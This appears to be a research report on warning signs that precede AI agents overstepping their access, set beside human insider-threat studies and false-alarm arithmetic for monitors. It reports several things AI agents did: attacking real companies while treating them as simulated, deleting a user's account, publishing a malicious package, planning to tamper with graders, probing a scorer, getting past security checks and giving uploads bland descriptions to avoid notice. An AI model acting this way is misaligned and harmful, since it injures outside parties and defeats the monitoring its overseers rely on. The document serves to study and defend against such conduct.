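Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it was using was real. When it met PyPI's bot protection at action 81, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It reached this view more than 1,300 actions before it published anything. It later treated the security companies' scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

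Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After more than 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised almost immediately that the website was real, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because it could reach it and the names matched. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. In four runs, the model mistook the same company for the target.

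In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a conflicting network address. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but another misconfiguration prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a machine belonging to an outside party, gained administrator access with a password from a file, and read one person's private information.

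| Model | How it described the systems it attacked | Did it test whether they were real? | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Other contestants' targets in a copy of the internet | Yes, at length, but reached the wrong conclusion | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | No systematic test | The session timed out |
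| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | No, it accepted that they were real | It lost access |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | No | It used up its budget |

A monitor that waited for a reality test would therefore have caught one of the seven runs. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or hide evidence in any of them, and reports no case of a model trying to find out who was watching. Opus 4.6's repeated attempts to quit were a better warning, because repeatedly trying to abort a task is a sign that something is wrong with it.

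### What replaying the transcripts showed

A transcript shows what a model did once, but not what would have changed its behaviour. Anthropic tested this by resampling. It cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen or added a message, and let the model continue from there many times. In the longer replays, another AI model made up the results of the agent's commands. If the edited replays differed from the unedited ones, the edit had probably affected what the model did.

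Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the original run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified a sign of reality in only about 1% of its actions, and had described the results as part of the simulation in 72%. The model could evidently recognise the signs but interpreted them differently in the middle of a plan.

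In the next experiment, Anthropic edited the results Mythos 5 saw just before it committed to publishing the package, making the internet look more clearly real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the edits. Those statements would have helped a monitor tell what the model had noticed, but would have been almost no help in predicting whether it would act outside the sandbox.

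Mythos 5's behavior clearly changed only when Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy. In those replays, it never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time Mythos 5 published the package.

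Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not see, up from 13% without that description. This is the closest the four incidents come to showing behaviour that changes with being watched, but it concerns only what the model admitted when questioned, not whether it checked for observers before acting. When the model admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

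The internal research model was less biased, but it also misread its own tests. Separate copies judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic replayed the testing period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

When Anthropic showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model left those targets alone in every replay, but then started looking for others that might be simulated. Operators therefore should not assume that an agent has given up because it correctly recognized that a target was real.

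The model's decision to stand down also seems to have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed the moment the model recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

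Anthropic got much better results by changing the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every replay that began when the model found its target dead, it quit within four turns. When the replay began during the reality tests, after the model had started looking for another route, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time, even though it apparently still had some reluctance to touch systems that might be real.

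Opus 4.7 rarely checked whether it had the authority to act. It already accepted that the company was real, so adding a record that showed the company had existed for years barely changed how often it acted against the website (69% of replays before and 67% after). The notice that access was not permitted reduced this much more, and a firmer note from the operator stopped all contact with the site. Without such prompts, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

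### Biased reasoning and where it comes from

Anthropic calls the pattern in Mythos 5 and the research model "biased reasoning," which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. The bias need not be deliberate. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. But the model's answers to follow-up questions contradicted one another, so they can't all have been honest reports of its beliefs.

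Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to the simulation, these tools picked up a signal that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The tools can produce made-up explanations, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

Training may have contributed, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure may have learned to assume it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one example, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket. The model was right that the purchase wasn't real, but this habit is dangerous if a model can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

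Anthropic had also prepared training tasks with a genuine obstacle that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It did not use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of these tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4 for the released model.

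The problem has decreased in later models but varies by situation. Claude Opus 5 held back in every replay of Mythos 5's decision about the malicious package, but almost never in replays of the research model's decision about its neighbours.

### AISI's replay of its own incident

In AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's open-source project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real" but still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

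In October, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting the malicious code. When a long run fills a model's working memory, the model summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the submission and replaced its misleading descriptions of real people as "personas" with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, and simulated the tools so that the replays couldn't harm anyone.

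With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 replays (consistent with a true rate of at least 86%, at 95% confidence). AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not all of these replays reached a harmful action.

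When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays. As in Anthropic's experiments, the model responded much more to an explicit prohibition than to facts that implied one. In practice, an operator would put such a rule in the instructions, where it might work better than in the model's own notes.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

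The models often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers identified 15 types of invalid justification. One of the most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign of a planted target, although many real developers keep such files. All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. If the models had just been careless, some of their mistakes should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

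Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the agent continued its attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that relied on the agent to voice such concerns would have missed many of these attacks.

### How often agents say they are in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It can make an agent more willing to attack targets that it thinks are fake, or lead the agent to behave especially well because it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

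Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated hacking challenges to study attacks on outside software, and had an AI model classify each agent's chain of thought. Most of the tested models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated in a majority of their runs. In many runs, the agent said at one point that the services were real and at another that they were simulated. Statements that they were real were more common for every model except GPT-6 Astra.

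GPT-6 Astra called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs and attempted to deliver malicious code in 32%. Only 11% of runs lacked the statement, so between 21% and 32% of all runs must have included both the statement and an attempt. That means between 24% and 36% of the runs with the statement led to an attempt, compared with 32% of all runs. As a warning, the statement could therefore have raised the estimated risk only slightly, from 32% to at most 36%.

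In 24% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its tool results were fabricated, and the other models did so in less than 10%. All of these statements were correct, since the tools were simulated. But agents also make such statements when they are wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where agents were doing real work, contained reasoning about being in a simulation.

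Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of its runs, yet it attempted delivery in 60%. Even if all of those remarks had come before an attack, a monitor that flagged them would have caught only about 3% of the attempts. More recent Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often and attacked less.

The test itself, rather than better training, may therefore explain part of their better behaviour. This matters for using evaluation awareness as an early warning, because the model that least often mentioned being evaluated was the most dangerous of these models.

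An agent may suspect it is being tested without saying so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it at least partly as a test of its conduct. The question itself may explain some of these answers, since it could have prompted an idea the model did not have during the run. But Mythos Preview's internal activity also suggested unstated suspicions.

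An operator can still learn from what an agent does after writing that its surroundings might be simulated. The research model then tested its surroundings, while Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing and went on with its plan. The useful sign is an agent that notices evidence of a real target and continues anyway. A monitor can detect this only by reading the agent's reasoning together with its next actions. Even then, the reasoning can mislead the monitor. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors had accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

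### Testing the grader and testing the monitor

The clearest examples of agents checking for oversight come from OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Their checks concerned an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. One agent that had already seen its flag by a forbidden route described itself as "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to find the evidence.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents also tried to observe the scorer. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't see what the scorer does next. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the message board when the scorer ran. On the morning of 9 July, several agents with little budget left tried this, and a few showed that some process had read the flag. Early on 11 July, another attempt revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

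These probes were a precursor to the break-in. They began nearly two days before the first data left Hugging Face, and they were directly connected to the break-in because most of the agents that joined it hoped to learn more about the scorer. But the agents had already regained unauthorised internet access on 8 July, before the first probe. The probes also often came from agents that were about to finish, while others carried out the attack, so a monitor that followed a single agent would rarely have seen a probe and then an intrusion.

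At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied clearly expressed interest in tampering with those transcripts. Under a looser definition that included other ways of interfering with the scorer, the figure was about 50%. In every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. One agent considered changing its record, asked itself whether this was ethical, and noted that the change would probably be detectable.

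Agents also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They usually did so when a check blocked their next step, so the reasoning came too late to predict the first attempt. It was closer to retrying after a refusal than to checking in advance whether anyone was watching.

Reasoning about human observers was rare and weak. In the strongest examples, agents gave malicious uploads bland descriptions, apparently to avoid attention at Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. The researchers also told them that OpenAI's dedicated search for severe deception was unfinished but had found nothing notable in the transcripts scanned so far. The investigators' AI-run scans could also have missed a few much clearer cases.

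A milder form of the same thinking appears in training. Anthropic used a classifier to find episodes in which Mythos 5 recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, or roughly one training episode in 100, the argument was that the tests would not check for the violation. The model usually guessed what the grader would notice without probing it. The guess came immediately before the violation, so detecting it would have given little warning.

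There is very little evidence that agents deliberately test whether they are being monitored before they overstep. Most of it comes from one large group of agents that investigated an automated scorer after they had already begun to overstep. None of the accounts from Anthropic, AISI or the investigators at OpenAI describes an agent that first checked whether people were watching, found that they were not, and only then sought more access.

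Incident reports are also likely to miss an agent that checked for monitoring, found it and held back, because it would have caused no incident and given nobody a reason to read its transcript. To find out how common such checks are, a developer would have to search ordinary runs, including those in which nothing went wrong.

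## What has insider-threat research found about early signs in people?

In security, an insider is someone who misuses access that an organisation gave them. Researchers have tried for more than two decades to work out what insiders do before they cause harm. Their evidence includes little about people who behaved the same way but did no damage, and the incident reports on agents have the same gap.

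### The Secret Service study of sabotage

In *Insider Threat Study* (2005), Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues examined 49 cases of computer sabotage at American organisations between 1996 and 2002. The team came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They found the cases in news databases, court records and Secret Service files. In each case, they worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

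In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer resented his shrinking role. He moved the company's manufacturing software onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. The company fired him for abusing his colleagues. A program he had hidden on the server then deleted the last copy of the software, which cost the company more than $10 million and led it to lay off about 80 people.

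The administrator showed both kinds of warning sign that CERT later distinguished. In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) call a sign behavioural if it concerns how a person acts or gets on with others, and technical if it involves computers. Bullying a coworker was therefore a behavioural sign, while moving the software and planting the program were technical signs.

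Moore and his coauthors re-examined 30 of the 49 cases, choosing those whose files were complete enough to model how sabotage develops. The two studies therefore describe many of the same people, but their figures differ.

| Sign before the attack | Keeney and colleagues (49 cases) | Moore and colleagues (30 of the 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering or stressful event | 92% | 97% |
| Concerning behaviour that somebody noticed | 80% | 97% |
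| Technical precursors | 27% took technical steps to set up the attack | 87% showed precursors that the organisation missed |
| Ways into the system that the organisation didn't know about | Not counted in this form | 75% |
| Told others about a grievance or a wish to do harm | 58% | Not counted in this form |

Most triggers were work-related. Losing a job was the most common (47%), followed by a dispute with an employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. The concerning behaviour was often mundane, such as lateness, absence, arguments with coworkers and poor work.

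The choice of cases alone can't explain the gap between 27% and 87% for technical signs. Moore and colleagues' 87% represents 26 people, who would still make up 53% of the original 49 even if none of the 19 people left out had shown a technical sign. The two teams must have counted different things. Keeney and colleagues counted deliberate preparation, such as testing a destructive program or installing a secret way back in. Moore and colleagues also included failing to make backups, failing to document software and inappropriate internet use at work. Many employees who never attack anyone do those things too, so the higher figure is less useful for prediction.

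The rise from 80% to 97% for behavioural signs probably has a different cause. If both teams counted in the same way, only about 10 of the 19 people with thinner files had shown concerning behaviour, compared with 29 of the 30 with fuller files. Thin files may omit such behaviour, in which case 80% is too low. Or investigators may look more closely into the past of someone who already has a bad reputation, in which case 97% is too high.

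The warning time varied widely. One company told a graphic artist that it planned to suspend him, and he vandalised its website the same day. A software developer waited three weeks after losing his job, then used a former coworker's password to log in, and came back a month and a half later.

Computer records were more useful for identifying the insider than for giving a warning. Investigators used system logs to identify the insider in 70% of cases, but people outside the security staff, including customers, discovered 71% of incidents, usually because something looked wrong or had stopped working. Insiders misused an account in 60% of cases, for example by logging in as somebody else. In 92% of those cases, nothing suspicious had happened on the account before the first incident.

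### What colleagues knew

In 97% of cases where an insider's behaviour caused concern, people at work knew about it. Moore and colleagues conclude that organisations often ignored these signs, but Keeney and colleagues found that the behaviour had consequences for the insider in 74% of cases where someone noticed it. Employers seem to have often responded to the behaviour itself, such as lateness or an argument, rather than to the risk of an attack.

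Fewer people knew anything specific. The insider's planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, mostly online. In 31%, other people had information about the insider's plans, intentions or activities. Keeney and colleagues give percentages for who these people were, which fit a total of 14 cases, nine of them involving coworkers, so coworkers knew something specific in roughly a fifth of all cases.

The study counted who had information but not who passed it on, so we don't know how many of them kept quiet. In one case, a technician emailed a coworker that he might end up "pummeling" the company's owner, and later resigned. He told a relative and a former coworker that he intended to harm the company. The owner, who had seen some of his hostility first-hand, let him keep his email access as a paying customer. Several weeks later, the technician changed the administrative passwords and deleted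 the billing system.

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers write that coworkers stay silent because they worry about ruining someone's career or suffering retaliation, or because they believe that management favours the person. Shaw and Sellers also repeat the 37% and 31% figures, but attribute them to a study of banks. Every detail matches Keeney and colleagues' results, so these are probably the same cases and not independent confirmation.

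### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers published their model in 2015 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. It arranges the signs into a path with four stages, which insiders tend to go through in roughly this order:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem, difficulty getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with hostile groups.
2. Stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial.
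3. Concerning behaviours, such as security violations, conflict at work or unreported foreign travel.
4. A problematic response by the organisation, which may do nothing, investigate badly or make matters worse.

The risk of a hostile act grows as these four factors accumulate. Few employees show all four, and a good response can still turn someone away from a hostile act at a late stage. The researchers cite Chelsea Manning, who gave a huge amount of classified material to WikiLeaks in 2010, as an example. Manning had been bullied and had lost jobs before joining the army, and was then reprimanded for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility. After Manning had a violent episode and was demoted, the army took away Manning's weapon but not the access to classified systems.

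The fourth stage is the least obvious, because a firm response can increase the danger. Moore and colleagues write that punishment may discourage further bad behaviour or deepen the grievance that caused it, depending largely on the person. Shaw and Sellers give the example of a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' communications and attacked the company's systems several years later. He blamed the humiliating way security staff had treated him.

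They probably overstate the share of sabotage committed by dismissed employees, though, putting it at more than 80% of incidents against critical infrastructure. In Keeney and colleagues' sample, 59% of the insiders were former employees or contractors, and only about half of those, or about a third of all the insiders, had been fired or laid off.

Moore and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which managers who trust their staff let monitoring lapse. The managers then see fewer warning signs, so the risk looks low and they trust their staff even more. The same could happen to an operator who cuts back on monitoring agents after a month without warning signs.

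CERT used similar methods to study other offences. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues) presents a preliminary model based on 35 cases of data theft. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) compares sabotage with spying. A later description of the critical path from CREST, a British centre for security research, adds "crime scripts", the typical steps people take to carry out such acts. These scripts may be the easiest part of the model to apply to an agent, because they describe actions rather than a personality.

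### Why known offenders are a poor guide

All these models start from people who did something wrong, so they lack a comparison with everyone else. Suppose that 40% of ordinary technical staff had also come to someone's attention for lateness, arguments or poor work. Given the 80% figure for saboteurs, such behaviour would then only double the odds that an employee was a saboteur. If the figure for ordinary staff were also 80%, the behaviour wouldn't change the odds. Keeney and colleagues' sample contains only saboteurs, so it can't show how common the behaviour is among ordinary staff.

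The sample also leaves out insiders nobody caught and incidents that organisations did not disclose. A careful saboteur who never argued with anyone is more likely to be missing than one who threatened the boss, which would make warning behaviour look more common than it is.

Successful interventions are missing from the case files too, because if a manager calms an angry administrator, there is no attack to record. This is a particular problem for the critical path's fourth stage, the organisation's response. After an attack, almost any response can be called inadequate because it did not prevent the attack. To show that poor responses raise the risk, researchers would need to compare them with how organisations treated similar employees who never attacked.

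Hindsight adds to the problem, as it does with OpenAI's timeline. A coworker interviewed after an attack may remember an odd remark they would otherwise have forgotten.

The researchers acknowledge most of this. Keeney and colleagues warn that their cases may not be representative, and Moore and colleagues write that such findings "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence". Shaw and Sellers say that only a small minority of people with the predispositions they list commit an insider act, and that the ability to predict who will is not well established.

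### A detection system tested on real staff

Watching everyone, including harmless employees, avoids part of this problem. Maloof and Stephens (2007) tried this on a large organisation's internal network with ELICIT, a system they built to detect people who used their legitimate access to collect information outside their duties. Ordinary intrusion detection would have missed these people because they broke no technical barrier.

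The researchers collected 284 days of network traffic and turned it into more than 91 million events, such as reading, searching for or printing a document. They then built 76 detectors, including one for search terms such as "proprietary" and another for employees who retrieved unusually many documents from people outside their usual circle. A third flagged anyone who printed from their office to a printer on a different floor, since someone stealing documents may not want colleagues to see the printouts. This was unusual behavior, as about 95% of documents went to a printer on the employee's own floor.

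No single detector was reliable, so ELICIT combined them into a daily score for each person. Three experts estimated how likely malicious insiders and harmless employees each were to do what the detectors looked for. The case studies lacked this comparison, but the experts based their estimates mostly on judgement rather than data.

To test the system, a separate team acted out thefts modelled on real spy cases, using their own staff accounts. An intermediary added one theft at a time to the records of normal activity, and the researchers did not know what to look for.

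| Simulated theft | Days active | Days flagged | First flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical information on aviation | 4 | 4 | Day 1 |
| Financial information, first tester | 1 | 1 | Day 1 |
| Financial information, second tester | 3 | 2 | Day 2 |
| Sensitive documents, taken by an employee about to leave | 4 | 4 | Day 1 |
| Large collection of documents unrelated to the job | 5 | 5 | Day 1 |
| Aviation software from an internal store | 2 | 0 | Never |

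ELICIT flagged the thieves on 16 of their 19 active days (84%). On an average working day, it also flagged 23 of 1,548 other users, a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Analysts could check that many people, but nearly all of them would be harmless.

The headline detection rate makes ELICIT look somewhat better than it was. The researchers ran eight thefts but dropped two from the results because a wrong setting on one tester's computer sent their traffic around the sensors. ELICIT caught five of the six remaining thefts, or five of all eight. It missed the software theft because all its detectors concerned documents. The testers were also told not to mix ordinary work into their thefts, which may have made the thefts stand out more than real ones would.

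Non-technical administrative employees made up 10% of users but accounted for 39% of the false alarms, so they were nearly six times as likely as other employees to be wrongly flagged. Their jobs required them to handle many documents from across the organisation, as someone stealing data might. Agents that maintain servers or test security would pose the same difficulty, because their normal work includes much of what a monitor would look for.

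ELICIT detected thefts that were already under way, not preparation for them. Its warnings were useful only because most of the thefts took several days, so an analyst who checked the previous day's scores could still respond while the theft was going on. Maloof and Stephens note that insiders of this kind act over days, months or even decades, as the FBI agent and Russian spy Robert Hanssen did.

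### Treating AI agents as insiders

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is the usual reference for comparing AI models with human insiders. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, made the same comparison in 2025, apparently slightly earlier. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

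In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (June 2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues extend the comparison to national security policy. They point out that AI models now run on classified American military networks, while most US insider-risk rules were written for "a person". They cite Anthropic's work as evidence that models have resorted to blackmail in research settings. They want government agencies to test models for misuse of their access, monitor them continuously, and decide in advance which behaviours would lead to a model losing that access.

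CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, updated its insider-threat guide in September 2026 for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees, but not agents that misuse their own access.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That is reasonable for the damage, since a deleted database is gone whoever deleted it, but it doesn't mean that the same warning signs come first. Martin and Mercer are more cautious, writing that security staff already struggle to find valid signs of emerging risk in people and that knowing what to look for in AI is even harder.

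### Which human insiders do agents resemble?

Agents have little in common with the saboteurs that Keeney and colleagues studied, who misused their access intentionally, mostly for revenge. The agents in the 2026 incidents were mainly trying to finish a task or score well on it. Pistillo and colleagues note that US definitions of insider risk also cover harm caused by accident or in the belief that one is doing right. Many agents would fit that description, but the sabotage studies excluded accidents, so their percentages don't apply to that group.

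ELICIT's targets are a closer match, because they used their legitimate access for purposes outside their assignment. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens write in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* that even well-set access controls don't protect against an employee who legitimately needs the sensitive information. The same applies to an agent whose task requires a powerful credential.

### From stressors to obstacles

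Of the four stages, stressors have the clearest counterpart in agents. Most human attacks followed a setback at work, and many of the agents' oversteps followed an obstacle such as a missing file, a failed login or an unsolvable task. The organisation can often see both kinds of trigger before anything else happens.

The remedy may be simpler for agents. Punishing an employee can worsen a grudge that lasts for years, but an agent with no memory of earlier runs can't carry a grudge into the next one. Letting an agent give up on a broken task can be enough, as it was in some of Anthropic's replays.

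Risk on the critical path builds up in one person over years, whereas among OpenAI's agents it built up in the model's training and in the messages that agents left for each other.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that acts against human intentions because of its training, without any outside attacker. It distinguishes agents that drift gradually, which leaves a detectable trace if an operator keeps records for long enough, from agents that behave normally until something triggers them. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect this kind of threat, but that is true only because it also defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly when tested. Several of the models behind the 2026 incidents also misbehaved in simulations, so testing can reveal some of the danger.

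Predispositions are much easier to measure in a model than in a person. Testers can put a model through the same temptation a hundred times and count the failures, which no employer can do with a job applicant. AISI did roughly this in its simulated hacking challenges. A model may behave better because it suspects a test, but job applicants also have an incentive to behave well in an interview.

### The signs that disappear and the ones that remain

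The most common human signs have no direct equivalent in AI agents. An agent doesn't arrive late, drink or fall out with its supervisor, and it has no finances or travel history to check. An insider-risk programme that relies on managers noticing mood changes would not work for agents.

An agent's chain of thought partly makes up for this. Only 58% of the saboteurs told anyone about a grievance or a wish to do harm, and 20% made a direct threat. Agents, by contrast, often write out what they are about to do. This is more direct evidence of a plan than signs of unhappiness in a colleague, although the written reasoning can be incomplete or biased.

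Agents also have something like coworkers, but in the Hugging Face attack none of them is known to have alerted a person. Fear of retaliation or of harming a colleague's career keeps people quiet, but it probably wasn't what kept the agents quiet, since one of them decided that reporting was not its task. Telling agents that reporting is part of their job might therefore help more than telling people the same, but that would need testing.

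Technical signs carry over best from people to agents, because a new administrator account or a login with someone else's password leaves much the same record in either case. A fifth of the saboteurs used unauthorised accounts they had created, and OpenAI's agents created such accounts too. With both people and agents, the first misuse of a valid credential may look normal. SecureWorld quotes Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, as saying that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

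### Speed, copies and comparison groups

The largest practical difference between employees and agents is speed. ELICIT scored each employee once a day, and some of its detectors counted activity in 15-minute blocks. A three-hour agent run could go wrong and end before a daily score was available, so methods designed for people would have to work much faster.

Comparing an agent with its own past is also difficult. Several of ELICIT's detectors checked whether an employee's behavior was unusual for that employee, but a newly started agent has no past. It may, however, have thousands of near-identical peers running the same model on similar tasks. ELICIT compared employees with others in the same job, but people with the same job title differ in their habits and duties. Copies of a model differ far less, so an unusual action by one should stand out more.

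Comparing an agent with those running beside it fails when many copies misbehave at the same time. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, an agent on the message board that didn't take part in the attack would have been the unusual one. A monitor therefore also needs to compare agents with earlier runs.

The same copies could also provide the comparison group that insider research has lacked from the start. Keeney and colleagues had no practical way to reconstruct how thousands of employees who never sabotaged anything had behaved at work. An operator can store the transcript of every run and compare how often each sign appears in harmless runs and in runs where the agent oversteps. The operator can also replay the moment before an overstep, as Anthropic did, which is impossible with a person.

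## How many false alarms would these signs raise?

Escalation attempts are so rare that even a sign few harmless agents show can produce hundreds of false alarms for every real one.

### Why a strong sign still gives mostly false alarms

Bayes' rule gives a sign's precision from the base rate *b* (the share of all runs that lead to an attempt), the sensitivity *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

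In an invented example, 10 of 100,000 runs lead to an escalation attempt, and a sign appears in 90% of those 10 runs and in 5% of the rest. An alarm on this sign goes off in 9 runs that lead to an attempt and in about 5,000 that don't, so its precision is just under 0.2%.

When the sign appears, the chance of an attempt rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 560, but an operator would still have to check more than 500 flagged runs to find one attempt. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because catching every attempt would add only one true alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.05% would raise precision to about 15%.

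Precision depends just as much on the base rate. Anthropic flagged Claude Mythos Preview in about 0.2% of training episodes for escalating its access when blocked, which is 20 times the rate in the example. At that rate, the same sign would have a precision of about 3.5%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this rule to ordinary computer networks. He imagined a small site whose machines write a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that affect ten records each. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records, just two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Several of the systems whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher.

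Axelsson also worried about how people would respond to false alarms. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, but nobody had tested this in computer security. In Anthropic's study, which partly tests it, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. The prompts were approval requests rather than alarms, but most were harmless, as most alarms would be.

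A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. Waiting works better against an intruder who stays for weeks than against an agent that may find a token in one step and use it in the next.

### What a second sign adds

An operator could require two signs in the same run before raising an alarm. Precision would then rise to about 3% if the second sign were as strong as the first and independent of it, both among harmless runs and among runs that lead to an attempt.

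| Alarm rule in the invented example | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Two independent signs | 8 | 250 | 3% |
| Three independent signs | 7 | 12 | 37% |
| Two signs, where half the harmless runs with the first also show the second | 8 | 2,500 | 0.3% |

Probing and credential searches probably belong in the last row, because they often have the same cause. An agent that can't open a file it needs may test what it can reach and then look for a password, whether or not it would ever use one. Once an operator knows that an agent is stuck and probing, a credential search is less surprising and less useful for predicting what the agent will do next.

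A second check can help even if it isn't independent of the first, as long as it examines the run more carefully. Anthropic's automatic check on Claude Code has two stages that read the same input. The first gives a quick yes or no and would block 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. The second reasons about the calls the first flags, which cuts that figure to 0.4% but raises the share of real overeager actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate, which determines how much an alarm should change the operator's mind, still improves from about 11 to about 208.

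The order of events may also be more informative than a count. One agent might read a settings file that contains a token, then hit an access error and stop, while another hits the error first and then searches for tokens. Both runs contain one error and one exposure to a credential, but only the second agent responded to the error by looking for a way around it.

Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated blocks are harder to interpret because a stuck agent tends to retry, so the blocks aren't independent. If they were, and each harmless call had a 0.4% chance of being blocked, three particular calls in a row would all be blocked less than once in 10 million times.

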